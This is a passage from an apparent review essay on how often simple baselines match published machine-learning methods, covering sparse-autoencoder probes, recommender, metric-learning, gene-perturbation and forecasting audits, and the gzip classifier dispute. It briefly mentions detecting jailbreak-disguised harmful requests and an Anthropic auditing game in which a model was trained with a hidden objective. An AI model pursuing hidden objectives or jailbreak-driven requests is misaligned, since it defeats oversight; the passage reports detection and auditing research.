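The last substitute concerns information spread across a prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. They took the maximum strength of each feature over all the tokens in a prompt, and did the same for each raw activation in their baseline. But a single raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum is not a useful number. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns which tokens to attend to:

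$$\text{score} = \sum_t \text{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q) \; (x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activations at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector $v$ scores each token. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that took the maximum over tokens won on 19.6% when the baseline still read only the last token. That fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole prompt, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

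### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a problem closer to AI safety and published the results in a forum post in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests from users, including those disguised by a jailbreak. They trained on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless, ordinary instructions from Alpaca. For the out-of-distribution test, they used collections of prompts and jailbreaks that the probes had not seen.

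They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as one that includes a dangerous request but asks only how many words it contains. A detector that reacts to alarming words would misclassify these prompts.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on new prompts from the original collections but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted that a probe restricted to a few features would ignore accidental patterns and generalise better.

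They suspected that their SAEs were at a disadvantage because the training data had not included a chatbot's own conversations. Further training on such conversations closed only about half of the gap.

In another experiment, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations $x$ when tested on held-out prompts from the original collections. On the out-of-distribution prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the further-trained ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered little on familiar prompts and more on unfamiliar ones.

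The baseline scored 0.999, so the SAEs could at best have tied it on this task. Smith and colleagues say they would have found a near-tie encouraging. They are unsure whether even a perfect SAE should be expected to beat the baseline. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the SAE may be missing some of the relevant directions. Accidental patterns may also have their own features, in which case a probe limited to a few features could choose them just as easily.

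The SAEs helped reveal a flaw in the training data before the test began. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two training collections, because the harmless collection contained questions while all the harmful prompts were instructions. Smith and colleagues cleaned up the data, which also helped the linear probe, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. They think they could have found the problem by simpler means, given more time.

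After this project, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have justified the decision. They also cite AxBench, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, a failed attempt to use SAEs for unlearning, and the small number of convincing successes. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind update and the study of 113 datasets, so the two negative results on probing are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations, but think the field has over-invested in them.

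### Random features

A linear probe can outperform an SAE whose features are real. Random controls test whether the SAE has learned real features at all. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 8B alongside three controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions of the features are random and never change. Training can adjust only when each feature is active, and how strongly.
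- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and may move a little, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide which text activates each feature are random. Training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the directions.

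The comparison used the standard tests for SAEs. Variance explained measures reconstruction quality, with 1 being perfect. Sparse probing trains a classifier on the one or five features most relevant to a concept, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature strengths between two prompts. For example, swapping in strengths from "Tokyo" should make a model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

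The table gives the results for one BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

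Besides the interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90, Korznikov and colleagues' summary compares the best control with the trained SAE on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The table shows that these two control scores come from different controls, and no single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing with one feature but is far behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

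The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model, given a written description of a feature, can predict which texts activate it. The soft-frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on this score too. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

With each run repeated three times, the trained SAE was significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across all layers, models and versions of the controls. Training therefore usually helps, but the improvement is small for a process that is supposed to discover a model's concepts. On single-feature probing, the frozen-decoder control keeps 87% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing.

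The soft-frozen decoder is also not completely random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is practically zero, so none of these directions can match a true feature closely. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Some of the decoder's good scores may come from this partial learning. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so partial learning probably doesn't fully explain the good scores.

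Causal editing is a poor test on the other two layers. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because every fact that should stay the same does, and the fact that should change doesn't. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. One control failed completely in training, explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485. The similar scores of trained and random SAEs on these layers therefore reflect the metric and provide very little evidence about the features.

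### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data in which the true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each example from about 20 of them. They counted a feature as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of the 3,200, although they explained 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, BatchTopK recovered 9% and JumpReLU 7%, nearly all of them among the most common features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance in this second setting, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

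Korznikov and colleagues report that TopK recovered the artificial features better than the other SAE designs, so the failure is limited to particular designs. TopK also came first on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.64, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.32 for BatchTopK.

On a real language model, the controls scored about as close to TopK as to the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success is an artefact of the artificial data. That doesn't follow, because they have shown that the scores they use on real models barely separate trained from random SAEs. Those scores might not show it even if TopK had found the real model's features.

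The paper's main claim has become narrower. The abstract of the February 2026 version said that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version claims that the standard metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It recommends training the three controls alongside any new SAE and examining the gap between them and the SAE on each metric separately. The random controls support the narrower claim much better than the original one.

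### Detection and discovery

The best defence of SAEs is that researchers tested them on the wrong task. If someone already has labelled examples of a concept, they can train a linear probe to find the direction that separates examples with the concept from those without it. An SAE is trained without the labels, and its features are a lossy summary of the activations, so it starts at a disadvantage. SAEs may be better at showing people concepts that they had not thought to label.

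Sam Marks, who had worked on finding hidden problems in language models, made a version of this argument in reply to the DeepMind update. He wrote that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce better probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and that this might be false however good the SAE is. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts.

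Another commenter pointed out that the model may have its own concept that only resembles the human idea of harmful intent. An SAE that found that concept would do badly on human labels but might predict the model's behaviour well. The commenter proposed testing whether SAE features predict when the model will refuse a request, which would be a fairer test of whether the features match the model's own concepts.

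Discovery tasks have simple baselines too. In an auditing game at Anthropic, teams had to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning and doesn't use the model's activations, was a good baseline for the SAE-based techniques. He takes the result mainly as evidence that people can understand training data without looking inside the model, which makes interpretability in general less necessary for this task. However, semantic search needs access to the training data, which outside auditors often won't have.

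Marks is more hopeful about using SAEs to correct a model when nobody has data that isolates the problem. His team had used SAE features, without labelled examples of gender, to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Later work showed that deleting gendered words did well on the same task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that the approach could still help where no list of words would capture the unwanted concept. That claim still needs to be tested on a task where deleting words fails.

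### SAEs in late 2026

Researchers still use SAEs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat them as one of the main ways to extract features. They also list known failures, including features that are never active, duplicates, and features that change with the random seed used in training. They distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims for useful safety interventions, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to fully explain how a model works. The negative results on probing matter most for pragmatic uses, while doubts about whether the features are real threaten the ambitious programme.

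*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) adds to the case against the metrics. It compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data performed about as well on reconstruction and single-feature probing, and sometimes scored higher on interpretability, but their features were mostly different. For one SAE on Gemma-2 2B, 2% of the features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

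The highest possible match is probably well below 100%, since earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. These results mean that training could use far less data when only good reconstruction is needed. However, a feature cited as evidence that a model represents deception may be missing from another SAE with nearly the same scores. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that a feature reappears before making claims about it.

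## How often a simple baseline matches a published method

The papers on steering and sparse autoencoders show that simple methods sometimes win, but they can't show how often. Researchers are more likely to publish such a comparison when the result is striking. Suppose a simple baseline matches 20 of 100 published methods, and critics write papers about only those 20. Their readers will see the baseline match the published method every time, although the true rate is 20%. To estimate the rate, researchers need to choose a group of published methods by some rule and re-test all of them.

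Papers that propose methods are biased the other way. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their own method was the best overall. The other study found no advantage over simple baselines, and was the only one to register its protocol in advance. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a dataset a model should use. New methods almost always win in their own papers, but results are more mixed when independent researchers run the comparison.

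### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will like. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four conferences for full-length papers that used deep learning to produce ranked lists of recommendations. They found 18 and could reproduce seven. For the other 11, they could not get both working code and usable data, even after writing to the researchers and waiting 30 days.

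Their simplest baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen. If $r_i$ is a list that marks which users chose item $i$, the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i \rVert \, \lVert r_j \rVert + h}$$

The constant $h$ lowers the similarity of items that few people have chosen. Suppose the same two people chose both items and nobody else chose either. With $h = 0$ the similarity is 2/2, or 1, and with $h = 10$ it is 2/12, or 0.17. If 200 people had chosen both, $h = 10$ would only lower it to 0.95. One of the seven papers had compared its network with this method but left out $h$, and another had tuned only the number of similar items to use.

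Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned each baseline by trying 35 settings. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top five recommendations included the item a person chose, for two of the neural methods.

| Neural method and dataset | Neural method | Best neighbour or graph method | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN, scientific articles (CiteULike) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| CMN, product reviews (Epinions) | 42.0 | 38.2 | 54.3 |
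| NeuMF, images (Pinterest) | 70.2 | 71.1 | 16.6 |
| NeuMF, films (MovieLens) | 54.9 | 49.2 | 30.4 |

"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) concludes that simple methods can often outperform six of the seven neural recommenders it tested. One of the six, NeuMF, clearly beat the simple methods on film data, where it lost only to SLIM, a linear model from 2011 that learns its weights. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20% on every dataset but had no consistent lead over SLIM.

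One reported success came from how the data was split into training and test sets. On the split its inventors published, SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations included 50% more of the relevant films than the best baseline's did. Popular films dominated that test set far more than they would in a random split. On new random splits, SpectralCF's top 20 included 18.4% of the relevant films, compared with 18.5% for a list of the most popular films and 29.1% for the best baseline.

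For their extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues searched six conferences, found 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours beat eight of the 12. When the baselines also included linear models and matrix factorization, an older technique that learns a short list of numbers for each user and item, only one network was clearly ahead, on one dataset. The rate is therefore 67% or 92% of the reproduced methods, depending on whether the added baselines count as simple.

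Neither figure covers the 14 papers that nobody could re-test. Across all 26 papers, simple methods would win 31% of the time (eight papers) if they lost to all 14, and 85% of the time if they beat all 14. Researchers who share working code may also be more careful with their baselines, so the 12 reproducible papers may not be typical.

The procedure also slightly favors the baselines, because a network has to beat the best of several. If a network and four baselines were equally good, the network would come first only about one time in five. This matters for close results like the one on Pinterest but can't explain the large gaps.

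### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can, for example, search for other photos of the same species of bird. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-tested 13 training losses, plus one of them combined with a special way of choosing training pairs. The oldest is the contrastive loss from 2006:

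$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0, \, d_p - m_{\text{pos}}) + \max(0, \, m_{\text{neg}} - d_n)$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between two images of the same class, and $d_n$ is the distance between two images of different classes. The loss is zero when $d_p$ is less than $m_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_n$ is greater than $m_{\text{neg}}$.

Musgrave and colleagues gave every loss the same network, tuned each with 50 rounds of automatic search on validation classes, and then averaged ten training runs. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. The last row is a count from their results, covering the 12 entries that date from 2016 or later.

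| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no metric learning | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| Newer entries ahead of contrastive | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Many papers had claimed to improve on the contrastive loss by more than 100%, but the best gain Musgrave and colleagues found was about 5%. They trace some of the exaggeration to a 2016 paper that trained the contrastive loss on only half as many pairs as there were images in each batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. Later researchers mostly copied that paper's low scores instead of running the loss themselves.

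Musgrave and colleagues call the actual improvements "marginal at best", and there were none on the bird dataset. On the car and product datasets, though, the best newer losses lead by three to four points, with error bars of around half a point or less. The rate at which a simple baseline matches a newer loss therefore varies widely by dataset. Their audit also provides little evidence about methods that change more than the loss, such as those that generate artificial training examples, because Musgrave and colleagues left them out.

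### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene in a cell and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the response, which could save experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. In one test, the networks trained on data from changing 100 single genes and half of 124 gene pairs, then predicted the responses for the other half of the pairs.

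The main baseline assumes that the two effects add up. If $y^{\varnothing}$ is the activity of other genes in unchanged cells, on a logarithmic scale, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ are their activity after changing gene A or gene B alone, it predicts

$$\hat{y} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

If a gene's activity is normally 5, but 7 after changing A and 4 after changing B, the baseline adds the two differences and predicts 6 for changing both. It uses no data on pairs, yet all seven networks had substantially larger errors.

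By construction, the additive baseline can't predict interactions, where two changes together have a surprising effect. The networks could in principle, but they predicted interactions no better than a baseline that always predicts unchanged cells. In predicting the effect of changing a gene not seen in training, none of the networks tested consistently beat the average response over the training genes.

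All seven networks failed, but three were not designed for this task, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues adapted them by adding a linear layer. The result counts most against GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation, whose inventors had claimed this ability. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also asked the networks' inventors to review their code. One group sent a correction, but the corrected code did worse, so the paper reports the original results.

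*Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three of these networks on ten datasets. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites newer benchmarks that use other metrics and show the large networks doing better, and it describes the question as open.

### Code evolution

In code evolution, a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the ones that score well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal, in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), compared it with two simpler methods in three domains: improving mathematical bounds, designing scaffolds (the programs that direct a language model's work) and machine learning competitions. They report that the simpler methods matched or beat code evolution in all three.

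In the competitions, each method had 24 hours and one graphics card. One of the simple methods beat AIDE, a code evolution system built for such competitions, in six of ten. If the two were equally good, the simple one would win six or more about 38% of the time, so this result supports calling them tied but not calling the simple method better.

Gideoni and colleagues found that results on the mathematical bounds depended mainly on how experts set up the search and what the prompt told the model about the problem. For scaffolds, the datasets were so small and the scores so noisy that code evolution often selected a poor design. A hand-written majority-vote scaffold did best. These findings explain why the simple methods did well, but three domains are too few to estimate how often simple baselines match the methods in code evolution papers generally.

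### Baselines written by a language model

Building a good baseline takes time and knowledge of the task, which limits how many papers anyone can audit. Ellington and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, write the baselines. They collected 36 tasks from open-access articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each article introduced a deep learning method for a task such as predicting how well a compound dissolves in a solvent.

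In each attempt, Claude could write one script and run it once, with 30 minutes, four CPUs, no internet access and no pretrained weights. A separate program scored the predictions against labels that Claude never saw. Ellington and colleagues ran five attempts per task and used the median score, leaving out attempts that produced none.

They scored each baseline by its simple baseline strength (SBS), the share of the published method's gain over a trivial predictor, as in the invented example in the first section:

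$$\text{SBS} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Here each $M$ is a score. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

The same percentage shortfall can produce very different ratios. On the solubility task, the trivial predictor's error is 1.102 and the published method's is 0.95. On a task about the strength of composite materials, the errors are 666.7 and 212. If a baseline's error is 5% larger than the published method's on each task, its solubility error is 0.9975 and its baseline strength is (0.9975 − 1.102)/(0.95 − 1.102), or about 0.69. On the composites task, its error is 222.6 and its baseline strength is about 0.98. The solubility ratio is lower because the published method is only slightly better than the trivial predictor on that task.

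Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline equalled or beat the published method on 12 tasks, or a third, so the median strength is not the share of published methods that simple baselines match.

The mean is lower because the baseline recovered less than half of the gain on six tasks, including predicting the energies of molecules and where in a cell a protein ends up. All six used raw sequences, structure descriptions or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features. But baselines came close to the published method on several other tasks with such data, so data type doesn't fully explain the poor results. All six tasks also had at least one attempt that produced no score. Across all tasks, 23 of the 180 attempts failed because the script crashed. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged.

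### How far to trust the 95.5%

The baselines were not always simple. The prompt specified "a reasonable baseline model", and only the limits on time, hardware and pretrained weights restricted their complexity. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a neural network library, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. If a small neural network matches a published one, that is evidence against the published design, but it doesn't show that the task can be done without neural networks.

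The documentation Claude read before each attempt included the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. Knowing that score could help someone decide when to stop improving a model, but Claude had little opportunity to use it that way because it had only one run per attempt. No script in the main study used its task's published score.

The documentation seems to have helped more by describing the tasks. For a task about predicting finger forces from neural recordings, the documentation specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The baseline's strength was 1.01 with the documentation and 0.15 in a second experiment without it. On three other tasks that appeared in both experiments, leaving out the documentation made little difference.

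Claude might also have seen the articles or datasets during its training. In the second experiment, on nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 with the full article and all the data, and 0.82 with the data but no text from the article. It fell to 0.17 with the abstract but no training data, and to 0 when Claude also lacked the test inputs. Claude therefore hadn't simply memorised the answers, though it may have remembered which kinds of model work well on such data.

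Two features of the comparison could shift the results either way. Ellington and colleagues used the published methods' reported scores rather than running the methods themselves. For 13 tasks, they also compared a baseline's score on one split of the data with a single published figure, sometimes an average, for several splits.

More computing time might have raised the baselines' scores. Their mean strength on the nine tasks was 0.88 when Claude had a single attempt and 0.96 when it had five hours to improve its script. The difference was not statistically significant, and in the longer runs Claude also had access to documentation that stated the published scores.

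The main obstacle to generalising is that every task comes from a study that made its data public. The rate for all articles would be higher than a third if researchers who share data also test their methods more carefully, or lower if shared data tends to be cleaner and easier to model. Ellington and colleagues chose the tasks without looking at any baseline results, so they didn't select striking cases. Even if the 36 tasks were a random sample, 12 successes would only put the true rate between about 20% and 50%.

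### Why the rates differ

| Audit | How it chose methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | All matching papers at six conferences, then only the reproducible ones | Simple methods beat 8 of 12, or 11 of 12 with learned linear models |
| Musgrave and colleagues | Mainly recent conference methods | The 2006 loss beat 12 of 12 newer entries on birds, 4 on cars, 3 on products |
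| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | Networks built for the task or adaptable to it | The additive baseline beat 7 of 7 on gene pairs |
| Gideoni and colleagues | Three domains | Simple methods matched or won in all three |
| Ellington and colleagues | Supervised tasks with public data from leading journals | Baselines matched or beat 12 of 36 |

Only the recommender audits started from a complete list of papers, and they could test fewer than half of those papers. The other four chose their methods or tasks in other ways, so none of the five gives a rate for all published papers.

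The audits with the highest rates were in fields where researchers already doubted the published methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite earlier evidence that simple methods could beat a neural recommender, and other studies had already found that simple baselines outperformed GEARS. Ellington and colleagues had no such doubts when they chose tasks across eight scientific fields, and their baselines matched or beat only a third of the published methods.

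Expert effort also differed. Specialists in recommendation knew which old methods to try, including two graph-based ones that other researchers had mostly ignored, and tuned them at length, whereas Claude had one 30-minute run. Specialists might therefore have matched more than 12 of the 36 methods, although they might have kept to simpler models.

Researchers who use a rule to choose papers still have some discretion. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) looked for recent, well-cited medical prediction studies with accessible data, published in journals above a certain impact factor. Many studies must meet those conditions, but they analysed five and re-ran four. Logistic regression was about as good as the published approach on one and slightly worse on another. On a third, it was slightly less accurate on the original heart disease data but more accurate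 on patients from other sites. On the fourth, it ranked patients by risk better. Each case is informative, but the four can't show how common each outcome is.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) measured more directly how often papers report weak baselines. It compared the scores in papers on graph data, such as networks of linked web pages, with the scores that other papers had already published for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method's score was significantly below an earlier published one. A paper may compare its method with a dozen others and under-report only one, so this doesn't mean that 67.1% of the claimed improvements were false. Even on the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were too low.

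None of the five audits covers AI safety methods. Athalye and colleagues' re-test of image-classifier defences comes closest, because it covered every defence of one kind from one conference. However, it measured how often the defences failed under attack, not how often a simpler defence did as well. The comparisons of unlearning, steering and sparse autoencoders with simple baselines don't give a rate either, because the researchers chose which methods to test. To get a rate for steering, researchers could follow the recommender audits by listing every steering paper at a few conferences, running the ones with working code, and comparing each method with a carefully tuned prompt.

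## How simple-baseline papers mislead

The audits in the previous section depend on many individual comparisons, and a simple-baseline paper can make the same mistakes in a comparison as the papers it criticises. Researchers who write these papers usually want the simple method to do well, as do readers who already suspect that a field has wasted its effort. The best-known failure is a 2023 paper on a text classifier built on gzip, a file-compression program.

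### Gzip against BERT

Gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. Two texts on the same subject tend to share words, so compressing them together saves more space than compressing two unrelated texts. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, used this to measure how far apart two texts are:

$$d = \frac{L_{\text{joined}} - L_{\text{small}}}{L_{\text{large}}}$$

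Here $L_{\text{small}}$ and $L_{\text{large}}$ are the smaller and larger of the compressed lengths of texts $x$ and $y$, and $L_{\text{joined}}$ is their length when gzip compresses them as one text. Suppose $x$ compresses to 80 bytes and $y$ to 70. If they share many phrases and compress to 110 bytes together, their distance is (110 − 70)/80, or 0.5, compared with 0.94 if they share almost nothing and compress to 145 bytes.

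The method classifies a new text by measuring its distance to every labelled training text and picking the most common label among the $k$ nearest. It has no training step, and the program is 14 lines of Python.

BERT was more accurate than gzip on each of seven English datasets. Jiang and colleagues drew attention by reporting that gzip beat BERT on five datasets unlike BERT's pretraining text: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, short texts in Filipino, and Chinese news spelled in Latin letters.

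Ken Schutte then reimplemented the method and questioned how Jiang and colleagues had scored it. They had set $k$ to 2, so when the two nearest texts have different labels, the method has to break a tie. Jiang and colleagues counted the answer as right if either label was right, whereas BERT had to name one label. Under the same rule, with four classes and four neighbours, one from each class, a method that had learned nothing would score 100%.

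On AG News, a dataset of headlines in four classes, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn* gives an accuracy of 93.7% under the generous rule, which counts a tie as correct if it includes the right label, and 86.3% if a coin toss breaks each tie. A coin toss gets about half of those ties right, so the 7.4-point difference implies that about 15% of the headlines had ties that included the right label.

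Another problem with the Filipino data was that its training and test sets were identical, so the nearest neighbour of each test text was the text itself. After selfhwa reported this in *Test data split maybe wrong?* to the site that hosted the data, the maintainers found and fixed a bug in the script that loads it. In Schutte's reimplementation, 90.4% of the distinct Kirundi test texts and 23.8% of the distinct Kinyarwanda ones also appear in their training sets.

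The table shows accuracy in percent on the five datasets. The fourth column avoids ties by using only the nearest text. The last column comes from *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, in which Opitz (2023) trained a linear classifier on TF-IDF word counts, an old baseline that Lin and colleagues had also used on legal documents.

| Dataset | BERT | Gzip as published | Gzip, nearest text only | Linear classifier |
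|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 83.8 | 89.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 |
| Kirundi | 87.9 | 90.5 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| Swahili | 89.7 | 92.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 95.2 | 97.5 | 95.1 | not tested |
| Filipino (test set = training set) | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 |

Without the generous rule, gzip no longer beats BERT on any of the four datasets that are still informative. The linear classifier, not gzip, was the good simple baseline for the three African languages. It beats BERT on all three, though the overlap weakens the Kirundi result in particular.

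Jiang and colleagues had themselves tested a linear classifier that used word counts, but only on the seven English datasets. It beat gzip on four of them even under the generous rule, and on all seven when gzip used only the nearest text. They left the classifier out of the table for the five datasets behind their main claim.

Opitz also replaced gzip's distance with a simpler one, the fraction of distinct words longer than three letters that appear in only one of the two texts. Over seven datasets, with fair tie-breaking, this distance averaged 74.4% and gzip 73.0%. The linear classifier averaged 87.8%, close to BERT's 88.1%.

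Jiang replied that the code had no bug, because an appendix to the paper says the scores are the maximum possible accuracy. The appendix does say this, and Jiang and colleagues applied the same rule to the other nearest-neighbour methods in their tables. But Jiang agreed that reporting only the maximum made the comparison with BERT unfair, and published new scores with random tie-breaking. With full training data, gzip then came first only on the Chinese news dataset. Jiang still recommends the method when labelled examples are very scarce and nothing is known about the data in advance, and reported that gzip beat every rival on four of the five datasets with five examples per class. However, in Opitz's own five-example tests, his linear classifier did much better than gzip, scoring 59.6% on Kirundi against 35.0% for gzip using only the nearest text.

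### One-layer forecasters against Transformers

The simple method's scores held up better in time-series forecasting, but readers overinterpreted them. The task is to predict the next values of a series, such as hourly electricity use, from its past values. According to *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026), the inventors of Informer set the standard test, which uses a fixed group of datasets and forecasts 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps ahead. Informer is a Transformer, the type of network used in BERT and today's chatbots.

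In 2022 Ailing Zeng and colleagues asked whether Transformers are effective for forecasting at all. They compared several with a model that has one linear layer:

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} w_{h,i} \, x_{t-i}$$

The forecast for $h$ steps ahead is a weighted sum of the last $L$ values, with a separate set of weights for each $h$. If electricity use repeated exactly every 24 hours, the model could forecast the next hour perfectly by giving a weight of 1 to the value 24 hours before it and 0 to everything else. With 336 past values and 96 future ones, the model has 32,256 weights, very few for a modern network. The best-known version, DLinear, splits the history into a moving average and a remainder, then applies a separate linear layer to each and adds the results.

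Zeng and colleagues reported that their simple baselines had lower errors than the Transformers on nine datasets, often by a wide margin. They also shuffled the input values and found that some Transformers' errors barely changed, which suggests those models made little use of the order of events. Shen and colleagues ran the same test on the LSTM.

In "Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?", Zeng and colleagues compared linear models that read 336 past values with particular Transformers that usually read 96. They found that a longer history didn't help the Transformers they tested, but other designs might have been able to use it. Many readers nonetheless concluded that Transformers in general don't suit forecasting.

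PatchTST, a Transformer published soon afterwards, had lower errors than the linear models on most of the tests in its own paper. Earlier designs had treated each time step as a separate token, but a single hour's reading carries little information. PatchTST instead uses patches of neighbouring steps as tokens. Like the linear models, it forecasts each variable separately, and it reads a longer history than the earlier designs. *Position* (2025) describes a later comparison of 12 deep learning models in which PatchTST had the lowest error when each model's settings were tuned separately, though the comparison gave few details of the tuning.

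The length of the history can also decide which of two elaborate models ranks higher. In *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer when both models read 96 past values, but lost to it when both read 336. A fair comparison therefore requires choosing the history length separately for each model on validation data, because a shared length can favor one model over another.

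Linear models remained competitive on the standard datasets after PatchTST. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) tests forecasters built on large language models. On ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from electricity equipment, the linear model DLinear has an average squared error of 0.423 over the four forecast lengths. That is lower than two of the three language-model forecasters (0.428 and 0.433) and slightly higher than the third (0.408).

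The result was very different on other data in *Time Series as Language* (2026), recordings of the load on cloud servers taken every five minutes. The table shows forecast errors divided by the error of a trivial predictor that repeats the last season, so values below 1 are better than the trivial predictor.

| Recording | Forecast length | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast storage | Short | 1.30 | 0.86 |
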